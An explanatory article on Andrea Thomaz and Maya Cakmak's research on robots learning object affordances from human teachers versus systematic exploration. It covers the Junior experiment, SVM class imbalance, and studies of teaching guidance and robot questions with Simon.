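# Andrea Thomaz and Maya Cakmak on robots learning about objects alone and with human teachers

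## The question and the Junior experiment

A robot that works among people has to learn what it can do with objects its makers never planned for. It can experiment alone or get help from people nearby, who most likely know a lot about everyday objects but nothing about machine learning. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, a 2009 paper by Andrea Thomaz and Maya Cakmak, used a small tabletop robot named Junior to compare data from untrained teachers with data from a systematic sweep the robot did alone. Thomaz and Cakmak concluded that a robot needs both kinds of experience, because people gave it more examples of rare effects but missed some effects that the sweep found.

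Thomaz was then an assistant professor at Georgia Tech, and Cakmak was her doctoral student. Thomaz is now chief executive of Diligent Robotics, which makes a hospital delivery robot, and Cakmak is a professor at the University of Washington.

### Affordances and how a robot learns them

The psychologist J. J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" in the 1960s for the possibilities of action that an environment offers an animal. Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, give two examples, a rigid horizontal surface that affords walking and a small, light object that affords throwing. Both affordances depend on the body of whoever is acting as well as on the surface or object. They also review Warren's 1984 experiments on stair climbing, in which people judged whether they could climb a step by the ratio of its height to their leg length. By the same reasoning, a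 robot ten inches tall may be unable to open a box that an adult opens easily.

Cakmak co-wrote that 2007 paper at Middle East Technical University in Ankara. The aim was to turn Gibson's rather vague idea into something a robot could use. Lecture slides from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reproduce the definition as a nested pair, (effect, (entity, behavior)). An agent applies a behaviour to an entity, a certain effect follows, and the affordance is the relation between them. This relation is defined as "acquired", so the agent has to learn it.

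In the Junior experiment, an affordance is something the robot can do with an object, such as lifting, rolling or opening it. Affordance learning means learning to predict an action's effect from the object's state beforehand. Roboticists still use the term in much the same way. According to the survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), affordance learning shifts the emphasis from recognising what objects are to inferring what actions they enable, though newer systems often make the prediction for every pixel of a camera image.

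Each of Junior's trials yields a record with three parts:

[initial object state; action; effect]

A made-up example is [green, nearly square outline, within reach; grasp; lifted]. The state describes the object before the arms move. With enough such records, the robot can predict that a grasp will lift a green, squarish object at a similar distance.

The predictions are made with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. Each trial is treated as a point in a space with one axis for each measured feature of the object. To predict lifts, for example, an SVM separates the trials that ended in a lift from all the others, using the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap between the boundary and the nearest points on either side. If no flat boundary works, a mathematical technique called a kernel allows a curved one. A new object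 is then classified by the side of the boundary on which it falls. Because a two-class SVM can predict only whether one effect will occur, Thomaz and Cakmak trained a separate one for each type of effect.

The points nearest the boundary determine its position. Ten more lifts of a cube from the middle of the workspace may therefore change little, while a single failed grasp at the edge of the robot's reach can shift the boundary noticeably. So it matters a good deal who or what picks the trials.

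### Socially Guided Machine Learning

Thomaz calls her general approach Socially Guided Machine Learning, in which the teacher and the learning machine are designed as one interacting system. In Georgia Tech's *Technology Review Names Tech Professor Top Innovator* (2009), she explained that robots will have to learn new skills from everyday people because it is hard even to list all the skills people will want from robots, let alone engineer them in advance.

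In ordinary supervised learning, a person gives labelled examples to an algorithm and gets predictions back. Nobody designs the process to feel natural to the person or to help them see why the learner is failing. Thomaz and Cakmak ask how people want to teach, so that the machine can accept that kind of input, and what the learner could reveal during learning to help the teacher choose better examples. They use the term "transparency" for behaviour that shows the teacher what the robot needs or does not understand. Junior had one such behaviour, an upward glance when it could not line up an object, and half the participants worked with it switched on.

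Thomaz and Cakmak make two claims for social learning. The first, a working hypothesis, is that it is better for the human, because people already know how to teach one another. They draw on Greenfield's studies of children learning language and weaving, in which the teachers kept adjusting their help to the learner's skill and success without being aware of how they did it. A robot designed to work with this habit should be easier to teach than one that requires input in its own format.

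They also say that social learning is better for the machine, which they concede is less intuitive. They argue that a teacher's choices add biases and constraints that simplify the learning problem. For example, someone who puts a box within the robot's reach, with the lid on, has already skipped many arrangements in which nothing would have happened.

The Junior experiment tests the claim about the machine much better than the claim about people. Thomaz and Cakmak trained the same kind of classifier on data from people and on data from a sweep, then counted correct predictions. No participant taught Junior through a less social interface, so the experiment can show how people go about the task, but not that they would have found another method harder.

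In *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, Thomaz and Cakmak place earlier work that used human input on a spectrum from guidance to exploration. Robots that learn by demonstration are at the guidance end, and they learn only when someone is demonstrating. Near the exploration end, a robot tries things largely on its own while a person supplies rewards or advice, which requires less of the person's attention but also limits the help they can give. Most of these systems stay at one point on the spectrum, and the person usually has to learn how to interact with the machine. Children, by contrast, explore alone and also make use of a teacher when there is one. Thomaz and Cakmak want robots to do the same, which was also a goal of earlier work with a robot named Leonardo.

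### The robot and its objects

Junior is a Bioloid robot shaped like a human upper body, about 10 inches high, with a webcam for a head. It has 8 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), which let it move its arms, rotate its torso and tilt its neck. It has two actions, poking and grasping. To poke, it swings one arm, which is good for batting or pushing things. To grasp, it swings both arms in a coordinated movement. Junior adjusts both actions to the height and distance of the object in front of it.

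The objects were a green cube, a pink cuboid, a blue cylindrical box with a removable cover, and two spheres, one orange and one red. The workspace was a straight 5-inch line on a tabletop in front of the robot, and the objects were placed somewhere along it.

Junior's vision software tracks patches of preset colours and measures each patch's colour, area in pixels, orientation, height and width. It then calculates eccentricity, the ratio of the patch's long axis to its short one, and squareness, the share of the smallest enclosing rectangle that the patch fills. Junior uses the neck tilt needed to centre an object in the picture to estimate how far away it is, assuming the object is standing on the table.

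This description leaves out weight and surface texture, both of which affect whether two small arms can hold an object. The choice of objects also makes the task easier than it would be in somebody's kitchen, because the robot could tell all five apart by colour alone.

Trials start without any command. Junior tilts its head at random until an object comes into view, centres it, and acts once the object has stayed still in the middle of the picture for about two seconds. The robot records the effect as a change in the object's state. The researchers then labelled every trial by hand with the most obvious category.

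| Action | Effect | What happened to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Lifted | It moved upwards until Junior dropped it |
| Grasp | Opened | The cover of the box came away from the bottom |
| Grasp | Other | It slipped and fell, moved away, or flew off during the grasp |
| Poke | Rolled | It kept going in the direction of the poke after contact ended |
| Poke | Moved | It shifted or turned in the direction of the poke until contact ended |
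| Poke | Tipped | It fell over around one point |
| Either | No effect | It did not move at all |

In both conditions a person labelled the results by hand, deciding what counted as rolling and what as merely moving, so even the "non-social" data contain human judgement. The two conditions differ in who chose the trials.

### Two ways of collecting the data

For the systematic data, Thomaz and Cakmak swept through every combination on a fixed list. The cube had 2 orientations, with a flat face or an edge towards the robot. The cuboid had 5, standing or lying and turned in various ways. The box had 9: one with the cover on, and eight more with its two pieces presented separately and facing in different directions. A sphere looks the same however one turns it, so each sphere had 1. The objects moved along the line in steps of a quarter of an inch, which makes 21 positions on a 5-inch line if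 both ends count. Junior tried both actions on everything:

(2 + 5 + 9 + 1 + 1) × 21 × 2 = 18 × 21 × 2 = 756 interactions

The sweep covered the listed configurations equally, which made its coverage of objects and effects uneven. The box, with half of the 18 configurations, took up 378 of the 756 trials, while each sphere got 42. The box can open only when its cover is on, which is true in just one configuration, so at most 21 of the sweep's 378 grasps could have opened it. If the researchers had listed fewer ways of laying out the separate pieces, opening would have made up a larger share of the data, even with the same robot and box. Thomaz and Cakmak acknowledge this and attribute the scarcity of rolling and opening in the systematic data to the design of the sweep.

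For the social data, Thomaz and Cakmak recruited 14 people from the campus community, 78% of them men. Each participant chose which object to present, where on the line to put it and which way to turn it. Each also decided when to stop, so the number of examples varied.

The researchers told the participants how Junior explores and said that their goal was to help it learn what it could do with the five objects. They asked the participants to place one object at a time, centred on the line, and to leave it alone once Junior had started an action, until its arms had returned to their resting position. They didn't mention the upward glance. The researchers filmed the session, and afterwards the participants answered 25 questions about it.

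The researchers made the job easier for the teachers in two ways. Each session began with only pokes or only grasps, and the participant decided when to switch to the other action, so people always knew what the robot was about to do to the object they were setting down. The starting action was balanced across participants. The researchers also fixed Junior's torso facing forwards, but this meant the robot could no longer turn towards an object off to one side, and it would not act on an object it could not centre.

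Participants taught Junior only by choosing examples and their order. Nobody moved the robot's arms, demonstrated a grasp or told it what had just happened. This is a strength of the design, since any advantage in the social data has to come from the participants' choices. Participants could also watch each result before setting up the next trial, while the sweep followed its list regardless of the results.

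The sweep is an odd stand-in for a robot learning alone. Thomaz and Cakmak call it "non-social" or "systematic" in the original paper, but *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* presents the same experiment under the heading of self versus social learning. Junior did not choose any of the 756 trials. The experimenters picked the orientations, the spacing and the limits of the line, and the robot acted on whatever was in front of it. Junior probably could not have run the sweep unaided, because a poke can knock a cuboid over and neither of the robot's actions is designed to stand one back up.

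In full self-exploration, the robot would choose its own next trial by some rule, such as returning to the positions where its predictions are least certain. Such a robot might have spent far fewer trials on the scattered pieces of the box and more on the few places where the cover comes off. The experiment has no such condition, so it compares human teachers with an exhaustive, evenly spaced list of trials.

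## What human teachers added to the robot's data and predictions

For both actions, Thomaz and Cakmak found that nothing happened to the object in a much smaller share of the participants' trials than of the sweep's. Lifting and moving, which were common effects, made up a larger share of the participants' trials. The share of rolling and opening roughly doubled. These were rare affordances, meaning effects that occur in only a few of the possible positions and orientations.

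### What people chose to show

The difference comes from how people set the objects down. In the grasping trials, they turned a flat face of the cube towards Junior 61% of the time, compared with half the time in the sweep. When they presented the box, its cover was on 43% of the time, compared with 11% in the sweep. People also mostly put objects within easy reach. None of this takes knowledge of machine learning, since most people would hand over a box with its cover on.

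People presented the box more often than any other object, as the sweep did, but their choices followed the number of affordances much more closely than the number of configurations. By Thomaz and Cakmak's count, the box has five affordances (lifting, moving, tipping, rolling and opening), the cuboid three, and the cube and each sphere two. Dividing the trials in proportion to affordances would give the box 5 in 14, or 36%, compared with half in the sweep. The box's extra configurations add few new effects for the number of trials they take up.

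People gave more examples of the orange sphere than of the red one, even though both have the same two affordances. The orange sphere is small and rough, so Junior can lift it over a wider range of positions than the heavy, polished red one. The participants used information about weight and texture that the robot didn't have. A classifier could pick up some of this information indirectly by learning that orange things lift more easily, but that wouldn't help with a heavy orange ball.

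Little of this seems to have been deliberate. When the researchers asked participants whether they had followed an order or emphasised any objects, over half said no, though several described objects as "boring", "interesting" or "fun".

### The order of the examples

People started with easy cases. For grasping, the most common first object was the green cube and the second most common was the pink cuboid. Both have flat sides that make them fairly easy to hold. Twelve of the 14 participants (86%) made their first placement within Junior's reach.

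The teachers also stayed with one object for several trials before changing to another. Of these runs, 85% ended with a positive example, while only 70% of all the examples were positive. If people had changed objects at arbitrary moments, the two figures should have been about the same. When asked, everyone agreed that they had presented the same object several times, and several said they had kept going until they got the effect they wanted.

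This order can't have helped the classifiers directly. An SVM computes its boundary from the whole training set at once, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Thomaz and Cakmak point out that an order-sensitive algorithm might give different results. For Junior, the runs mattered only because they changed which trials took place. A teacher who keeps adjusting the box until the cover comes off will add at least one opening to the data.

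### Finding rare effects

Even with its cover on, the box opens only within a limited range of distances, so the spacing of a sweep is hard to choose. Suppose the range is half an inch wide. A sweep in one-inch steps could miss it entirely. Quarter-inch steps would place the box within it two or three times, and eighth-inch steps four or five times. But eighth-inch steps would need 1,476 trials instead of 756, and nearly all the extra trials would fail too. The robot would get more openings, but they would still make up about as small a share of its data.

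The participants adjusted the spacing between the box's positions as they went, moving it in very small steps where it could open and trying only a few positions elsewhere.

There is a mathematical reason why one success can be so valuable. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, consider a learner that has to locate an interval between 0 and 1 by asking whether individual points are inside it. To reduce its error to ε, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε questions, because it may have to search most of the line before it hits the interval. If somebody gives it one point inside, it can find each end by repeatedly halving the remaining gap, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) questions. For an error of 1%, ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 questions against about 14.

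The distances at which Junior can open the box form an interval of this kind, but the parallel is loose because the participants took small steps instead of halving the gap, and Junior didn't choose any questions. Still, the parallel suggests why finding the first distance that works may take the most attempts.

Robots that explore without a teacher face the same difficulty. In *Building an Affordances Map with Interactive Perception* (2019), a robot in a toy kitchen learned what it could push or lift and which buttons it could press. With uniform random sampling, it had very little chance of a successful lift or button press, so the researchers made it gather at least 10 examples of each class at the start. Pushing did not need this step because successes were more common.

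### The ball in the basket

One participant found an effect that the sweep could not have produced. Participants were told to place one object at a time, but this person tried two, the bottom of the box and a sphere. When the sphere was in front of the open container, Junior grabbed it and consistently dropped it inside. Thomaz and Cakmak call this the basket affordance. They estimate that a systematic search over pairs of objects would take roughly 67,000 trials, and that about 5 of them would end with the sphere in the container.

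They don't show the calculation, but a simple count comes out very close. The 18 configurations make 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs, and two objects with 21 possible positions each have 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of positions:

153 × 441 = 67,473 trials

Some of these pairs are impossible, such as the single cube in two orientations at once, so the real number would be lower. Five successes in 67,000 trials is about one in 13,400. At an assumed ten seconds per trial, the robot would need nearly eight days of continuous running to complete them all.

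This example is striking, but it is one discovery by one person. Junior could not represent it, because each of its records describes the state of a single object. The classifier comparison did not include it either. Trying every pair everywhere is also close to the slowest possible search. A robot that had already learned that it drops whatever it lifts could skip most of those trials by testing only arrangements with something underneath.

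Even so, the participant contributed an everyday idea that Junior lacked, that a ball might go into a container. Some newer robots use video to choose what to try. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), researchers trained a control program on videos of people and then let it guide a robot's practice, which produced about 400 episodes, both successes and failures, in about three hours. The videos helped suggest interactions but were often too imprecise about where the gripper should touch an object, so the researchers used a separate procedure to move the gripper to the contact area.

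### How the classifiers compared

To see whether the choice of examples affected what Junior learned, Thomaz and Cakmak trained SVMs on four kinds of data.

| Training data | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Systematic | The complete sweep |
| Everyone | The examples of all 14 participants, pooled |
| Random subsets | Random draws from the sweep, each as large as the average participant's data |
| Individuals | Each participant's examples on their own |

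The random subsets allow a fair comparison with single teachers. Without them, if one person's short session did worse than the full sweep, the cause could be either poor examples or too few of them.

Thomaz and Cakmak then tested each classifier on two sets of examples, one drawn from the systematic data and one from the social data. Each set had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and the scores are averages over 10 random draws. The published results cover lifting, opening, rolling and moving, but not tipping, which some participants never noticed.

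Social training did better on rolling and opening in both tests. On lifting and moving, the two kinds of training scored about the same, and which one was slightly ahead depended on the test. Thomaz and Cakmak give the scores only in bar charts and report no significance tests for them, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

The result on the systematic test is more persuasive, because a classifier should normally do best on examples from the same source as its training data. Thomaz and Cakmak don't mention keeping the test examples out of the training sets. If they didn't, the classifier trained on the full sweep had already been trained on every example in the systematic test, and it still predicted rolling and opening less well than the social classifiers did. In that case, the same overlap would also have inflated the social classifiers' scores on the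 social test.

The amount of data also mattered. The two complete sets generally did better than the random subsets and the sets from individual teachers, and Thomaz and Cakmak conclude that one person may not provide enough examples in a single sitting. They suggest adding longer training, several teachers or self-exploration. But some individual teachers' sets did nearly as well as the complete sets, with far less data than the sweep.

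### Why the sweep produced pessimistic classifiers

Thomaz and Cakmak attribute the gap on rolling and opening to how rarely the sweep produces these effects. Training on such unbalanced data gives "pessimistic classifiers" that mostly predict that the effect won't happen.

If an effect occurs in 5 of every 100 training examples, a classifier that always predicts "no" is right on 95 of them. On a balanced test, it gets every negative right and every positive wrong, so it scores 50%, no better than chance. Opening was about this rare in the sweep, occurring in no more than 5.6% of the grasps.

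An SVM can settle on "no" because of the way it counts errors. Chang, Park and Yan (2026), in *Using SVM to Estimate and Predict Binary Choice Models*, write the quantity that a standard linear SVM minimises as

Σ max(0, 1 − y(α + x′β)) + λ‖β‖²

Here x is the list of measured features, and y is +1 if the effect occurred and −1 if it didn't. The classifier's score is α + x′β, and a positive score means the classifier predicts the effect. The sum runs over all the training examples, and the last term favours a wide margin.

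If the classifier gives every example a score of −1, with β = 0, each negative example adds a loss of max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 and each positive one adds max(0, 1 + 1) = 2. With 5 positives and 95 negatives, the total loss is 10. A boundary that picks out the positives is better only if its total loss is below 10, including the loss from any negatives that end up on the wrong side or too close to the line. If successes and failures look similar on camera, there may be no such boundary. The participants roughly doubled the share of positives for rolling and opening, which roughly doubled the loss from classifying everything as negative.

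The arithmetic is only an illustration, and Thomaz and Cakmak don't report whether Junior's SVMs were linear or used a kernel. But Chang and colleagues describe the same failure as well known, with a linear SVM simply predicting the larger class when one class is far larger than the other.

Other learning methods also have trouble with imbalanced data. Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, reviews results from 26 two-class data sets. When the common class was 5 to 10 times as large as the rare one, the error rate on the rare class was more than ten times that on the common class. Weiss argues that overall accuracy is a poor measure for such data, since the rare class is usually the one people care about. That seems right for Junior, which would be of little use with boxes if it never predicted that one would open. However, a balanced test favours classifiers that predict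 an effect more readily. If the effect occurred only 5% of the time and a false alarm were as bad as a miss, a classifier that rarely predicted the effect might be hard to beat.

### Would reweighting have done the same job?

Thomaz and Cakmak don't test the possibility that the sweep's data were good enough and the SVM just needed a different setting. Class weights, a common option, make errors on the rare class count for more. In the example above, a weight of 19 on each positive raises the penalty for always answering "no" to 2 × 19 × 5 = 190. The penalty for always answering "yes" is also 2 × 95 = 190, so neither answer starts with an advantage. Chang and colleagues show that class weights eliminate the linear SVM's failure.

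*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) also supports correcting for class size. It shows why overfitting hurts the rare class more, and that adjusting the margin for class size is crucial for limiting the harm. But the theory is for data where the number of features is comparable to the number of examples, and Junior's data had about eight features and hundreds of trials.

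Thomaz and Cakmak report no class weights, but they suggest that a robot could apply different learning methods to social and non-social data, which is compatible with the objection. Weiss gives another reason to take the objection seriously. Adding examples of a rare class gives the learner more information about where the effect occurs, but also makes it more likely to predict that effect. The published scores don't separate these two changes. The second alone could raise the score on a balanced test, and the researchers could have produced it without teachers.

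But reweighting cannot supply cases that the sweep never sampled. Weiss distinguishes relative rarity, where one class is much smaller than the other, from absolute rarity, where there are too few examples to learn from. A set with 10,000 positives and 1,000,000 negatives has the same proportions as one with 10 and 1,000, but poses a very different learning problem. Copying the 10 positives adds no new information and can lead to overfitting. The participants helped by providing new examples.

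If the box opens at one of the sweep's positions and stays shut at the next, a quarter of an inch away, the true limit could be anywhere in between, and reweighting those two trials won't locate it. A person can halve the uncertainty by trying the box midway between the two positions. Reweighting seems likely to close more of the gap on rolling than on opening, because the sweep poked the spheres often enough to record a fair number of rolls. It couldn't help with the basket, because the sweep has no examples of it.

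Work on classifying web pages also suggests that finding rare cases is the harder problem. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, compared two ways of using human effort to detect pages that advertisers would avoid, such as those with hate speech. People could either label pages that an algorithm had selected, typically the ones it was least certain about, or search for examples of each class themselves. Searching did much better when one class was much rarer than the other. With 10,000 ordinary pages for each rare one, neither random sampling nor selection by uncertainty could reliably find any rare pages in 10,000 draws. A robot that chose its own trials by uncertainty might get stuck in the same way if it had never seen the box open.

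However, Attenberg and Provost simulated the human searchers by drawing at random from pages that already had labels. They acknowledge that real people could do better if the first examples they found were especially informative, or worse if their habits kept them from finding certain kinds of example.

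## Where people's teaching differed from what the learner needed

Four of Junior's 14 teachers (29%) never noticed that a poke could tip some of the objects over, so their data contained no examples of tipping. Most of the 14 also didn't notice that Junior could grasp objects very close to it. They placed objects at a comfortable distance, where the grasp looked more natural. Thomaz and Cakmak attribute these gaps to people's inexperience with the robot and the objects, and suggest self-exploration as a way to fill them.

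Cakmak's doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), reports the same sessions in more detail. Some people's data had no examples of the box opening either, so the teachers were good at finding rare affordances as a group, but not all of them were individually. Each person gave between 37 and 115 trials, compared with 756 in the sweep, and one gave only 10 grasping trials, none with a sphere. Classifiers trained on one person's data were right only about 60% of the time, on tests where guessing would score 50%. Together, the 14 people gave more than 1,000 trials, more than the sweep, which probably helps explain why their pooled data did better.

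Cakmak also argues that people showed Junior the wrong examples first. An SVM depends most on borderline trials, in which the effect barely happens or barely fails. People tended to start with one object right in front of the robot and another plainly out of reach, and to try the edge of its reach only later. The order itself makes no difference to an SVM, but a teacher who starts with the obvious cases and stops early gives few borderline ones.

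### Interrupted actions

People often ignored the instruction to leave the objects alone until Junior had finished. Some held their hands under a lifted object to catch it, then took it away before the action ended. When an action had clearly failed, several people moved the object for the next attempt while Junior's arms were still moving.

Thomaz and Cakmak think the timing of the interruptions could help a robot work out which part of its action matters, because people step in once the effect is complete or clearly isn't going to happen. The important part of a successful grasp is the lift, not the drop that follows, while in a failed grasp it is the moment when the arms have met and start to rise without the object.

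This is plausible, but Junior made no use of the interruptions, and the paper doesn't report how many there were or how closely they matched the effects. Interruptions could also make the robot's own effects harder to identify, because a teacher who takes an object away changes its state, just as a grasp does. The researchers could allow for this when they labelled the trials, but a robot labelling its own trials would have to separate its effects from the teacher's.

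### The upward glance

If an object was too near, too far or off to one side, Junior couldn't centre it, and nothing happened. In half the sessions, Junior then tilted its head up as far as it would go, roughly towards the face of someone sitting opposite, and back down.

Thomaz and Cakmak expected the glance to speed up people's responses. They measured recovery time, the time a person took to respond to the error minus that person's usual time between trials. They left out two people who had made only one such error.

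The mean recovery time was 11.69 seconds with the glance and 13.57 seconds without it, but the difference was not significant. After the researchers removed one outlier from the glance group, that group's mean fell to 5.93 seconds and the difference became significant (p < .05). They attribute the outlier to distractions and the number of errors in that session, and leave confirmation to future work.

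Thomaz and Cakmak write in the abstract that Junior "successfully used transparency to mitigate errors". This claim is too strong for a result that depends on dropping one person, especially as they mention no rule for outliers set in advance. Their test also seems to count every error as a separate observation. The reported degrees of freedom imply 97 errors from 12 people, including 23 from the person they removed. One person's errors are likely to resemble each other, so they carry less information than 97 independent observations would.

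The other observations are more encouraging. Everyone in the glance group noticed the glance, and nobody in the other group mistook a different head movement for one. Without the glance, people kept waiting because they thought Junior might start at any moment. Two of those sessions stalled until the participants asked for help and the experimenter reminded them to centre the objects. No session with the glance stalled, although the difference is small with seven people in each group. Errors also became rarer in the second half of the glance sessions, but practice alone could explain that.

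None of the participants could say exactly what the glance meant. They thought Junior couldn't see the object or was confused, so they moved it.

### Comparing people with an optimal teacher

In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz used a task for which the best possible set of examples is known, which nobody had worked out for Junior's more complex task. Their robot, Simon, was a humanoid torso that learned about pairs of paper shapes. The 24 shapes came in four colours, three outlines and two sizes. The teacher placed one shape above another, then either told Simon whether the pair was a "house" or asked Simon to say.

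Each pair has six features: the colour, shape and size of the top piece and of the bottom piece. A house is a pink triangle above a square, so only three of them matter (top colour, top shape and bottom shape).

Simon's possible hypotheses are lists of the feature values that a house must have. The version space is the set of hypotheses still consistent with the examples given so far, and an optimal teaching sequence is the shortest series of labelled examples that leaves only the correct one. For this kind of concept, with r relevant features out of n, the greatest number of examples an optimal teacher needs is

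min(r + 2, n + 1) = min(3 + 2, 6 + 1) = 5

One such sequence for the house is:

| Example | Label | What follows from it | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pink triangle above large yellow square | House | Each of the six features may or may not matter | 2⁶ = 64 |
| Small pink triangle above small green square | House | Top size, bottom colour and bottom size don't matter | 2³ = 8 |
| Small orange triangle above small green square | Not a house | Top colour matters | 4 |
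| Small pink circle above small green square | Not a house | Top shape matters | 2 |
| Small pink triangle above small green circle | Not a house | Bottom shape matters | 1 |

The second example is so effective because it changes all three irrelevant features at once. If it had changed only one, 32 hypotheses would have been left. A negative example, however, should change only one feature. If the third example had changed both the colour and the shape of the top piece, Simon could not have told which change mattered and could have ruled out only the hypotheses in which neither matters, leaving six instead of four.

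Twenty-four people taught Simon the concept of a house without any teaching advice. Twenty-two of them began with a positive example. Over 40% of all their examples were houses, although houses make up only 16 of the 552 possible pairs, so these teachers also gave the robot a well-balanced set. But only two people gave a positive example of the most informative kind, which changes all three irrelevant features. About a third of the negative examples were maximally informative, and the rest either added nothing or changed too much at once.

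Six of the 24 teachers identified the concept exactly, needing 10.7 examples on average, about twice the optimal number. Fourteen got Simon to classify every pair correctly, which is easier because Simon answered by a majority vote of the remaining hypotheses. The voting also made it harder for teachers to see what Simon still had to learn. Near the end of teaching, the remaining hypotheses differ on only a few pairs, so a teacher who tests Simon on a random pair will nearly always get the right answer and may well conclude that Simon has learned the concept.

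### Asking people to teach differently

In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon on a screen. They all taught the house first, without advice. The second concept was an ice cream, a circle above a yellow triangle. Before people taught it, Cakmak and Thomaz asked half of them to use as few examples and questions as possible, and explained the optimal strategy to the other half in plain words.

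| Result | No prompt (20 people) | "Fewer examples" (10) | "Strategy" (10) | Optimal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who identified the concept exactly | 8 | 2 | 3 | n/a |
| People whose robot classified every pair correctly | 18 | 7 | 9 | n/a |
| Hypotheses left, averaged over the first five examples | 41.3 | 26.2 | 18.4 | 15.8 |

Both groups made faster progress over the first five examples than people had without a prompt, and the strategy group was significantly faster than the other. Everyone had already taught one concept, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but not the difference between the two prompts.

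Neither prompt helped people finish. Those asked to use fewer examples chose much the same mix of good and bad ones as before, and Cakmak and Thomaz think they stopped too early. In the strategy group, seven of the ten handled the positive examples correctly. With the negative ones, they changed one feature at a time, as instructed, but often changed the same feature again. For example, once the learner knows that a circle above a pink triangle is not an ice cream, a circle above a green triangle adds nothing. Negative examples that changed too much fell from 21% of all examples to 3%, but uninformative ones rose from 19% to 34%. Only one person in the group taught the concept in five examples.

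### Teaching guidance

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tried the same idea with more people. They call it teaching guidance, meaning instructions on which examples help a particular learner most. In their first experiment, 160 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry face, which had the outer ends of its brows raised and its mouth turned down. The faces had 8 or 16 features with two possible values each, and between two and eight of these features defined the type.

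Eighty people got step-by-step guidance based on the optimal strategy. The other 80 got no guidance, but the researchers promised a bonus to whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. After the optimal number of examples, the robot's average accuracy was 0.82 with guidance and 0.39 without it. By the end, 41 of the guided teachers had identified the concept exactly, compared with 17 of the others.

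The 0.39 makes this robot's performance sound worse than it was, because the robot gave an answer only when all the remaining hypotheses agreed and otherwise said it was not sure. It never gave a wrong answer, but it couldn't yet answer for most faces. The gap might have been smaller with Simon's majority voting.

Even with guidance, only 17 of the 80 people taught optimally, although 57 reported no problems. Fourteen said they had trouble following the steps, and all of them said the negative examples were the difficulty. For these, they had to undo the previous change before making the next one and remember which changes they had already shown. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that stores earlier examples.

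They also tested looser advice to choose borderline cases, such as pictures of other animals that are easy to confuse with polar bears. In the polar bear experiment, the advice improved accuracy after five examples, but both groups were close to perfect by the end. It would probably suit Junior's SVMs better than a fixed series of steps, because Junior's measurements vary continuously.

People don't find these strategies by themselves because they don't know how the learner works and may assume that it learns as a person would. Changing one feature at a time makes sense with a human pupil, who may struggle to keep track of several changes at once. In a 2012 Georgia Tech news release, Cakmak compared the problem to training a dog, which also doesn't learn as humans do. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that people's examples might be optimal for some other learner.

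Guidance is of limited use for affordance learning because it helps people teach a concept they already understand. The researchers had given everyone the definition, and the screen highlighted the relevant features. Junior's teachers, by contrast, were still finding out what the robot could do. Advice about borderline examples wouldn't have helped someone who had never seen a poke tip a cuboid over.

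### A robot that asks questions

A robot can also ask for the examples it needs. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach Simon four concepts, each with three relevant features. Simon asked no questions in one session. It asked one after every labelled example in another, only under certain conditions (such as after an uninformative example) in a third, and only when the teacher invited one in the fourth. To form a question, Simon looked for a pair that split the remaining hypotheses most evenly, then asked the teacher to swap in a particular piece, such as a large pink circle.

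When Simon asked no questions, six of the 24 teachers identified the concept exactly. According to Cakmak, all 24 did so when Simon asked every time, 23 when it asked under certain conditions, and 20 when it waited for an invitation to ask.

The data for teaching without questions come from the same 24 sessions that Cakmak and Thomaz compared with an optimal teacher. Those sessions always came first and always used the house, so practice and the choice of concept could both have contributed to the improvement. But practice alone seems unlikely to explain an increase from 6 to 24, because people teaching their second concept in the simulated experiment were no better at identifying it exactly, even with a prompt.

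Questions also made people less likely to stop too soon. Without them, teachers estimated Simon's accuracy at 88% on average when it was 78%, but when Simon asked questions, they slightly underestimated it. However, people felt less in control when Simon asked after every example, and one said it "turned my brain off". Of the two less insistent versions, two-thirds of people preferred the one that let them invite the questions. Teachers also ignored between a fifth and a third of the questions, some of which were uninformative because Simon could ask for only one piece to change at a time.

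The questions also have to be clear. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes an earlier pilot with nine people in which Simon asked questions by pointing at a piece, looking towards a group of shapes and lighting its ears in the colour it wanted. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures didn't understand them as questions about particular examples. Junior's glance had to convey much less, since people only needed to notice that something was wrong with the object in front of them.

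Good teaching still helps a learner that can ask questions. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) report that for concepts with six two-valued features, an optimal teacher needs at most 7 examples, while a learner that chooses every example itself may need from 10 to 64. As with opening the box, the slow part is finding a first positive example, which a person who knows the concept can supply immediately. If all six features matter, only one of the 64 possible combinations is positive.

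Cakmak and Thomaz therefore propose splitting the work. The teacher would give two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature, and the robot would then ask about the remaining features one at a time. For the house, this takes two examples and three questions, which still matches the optimal total of five. The robot would keep track of which features it had tested, the part that people found hardest.

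## Other comparisons, and combining guidance with self-exploration

Junior never chose its own trials, so the experiment couldn't compare learning from a human teacher with learning by a robot that explores by its own rules. Thomaz had already worked on a robot that explored this way in Cynthia Breazeal's research group at the MIT Media Lab.

### Leonardo and the puzzle box

Leonardo is an expressive robot with about 65 degrees of freedom. It used reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, by Thomaz and Breazeal, describes how the robot sets its own goals. When something unusual happens, such as a light changing colour, a "novelty" drive rises and the robot creates a task with that event as its goal. It gets a reward of 1 whenever an action achieves the goal and 0 otherwise.

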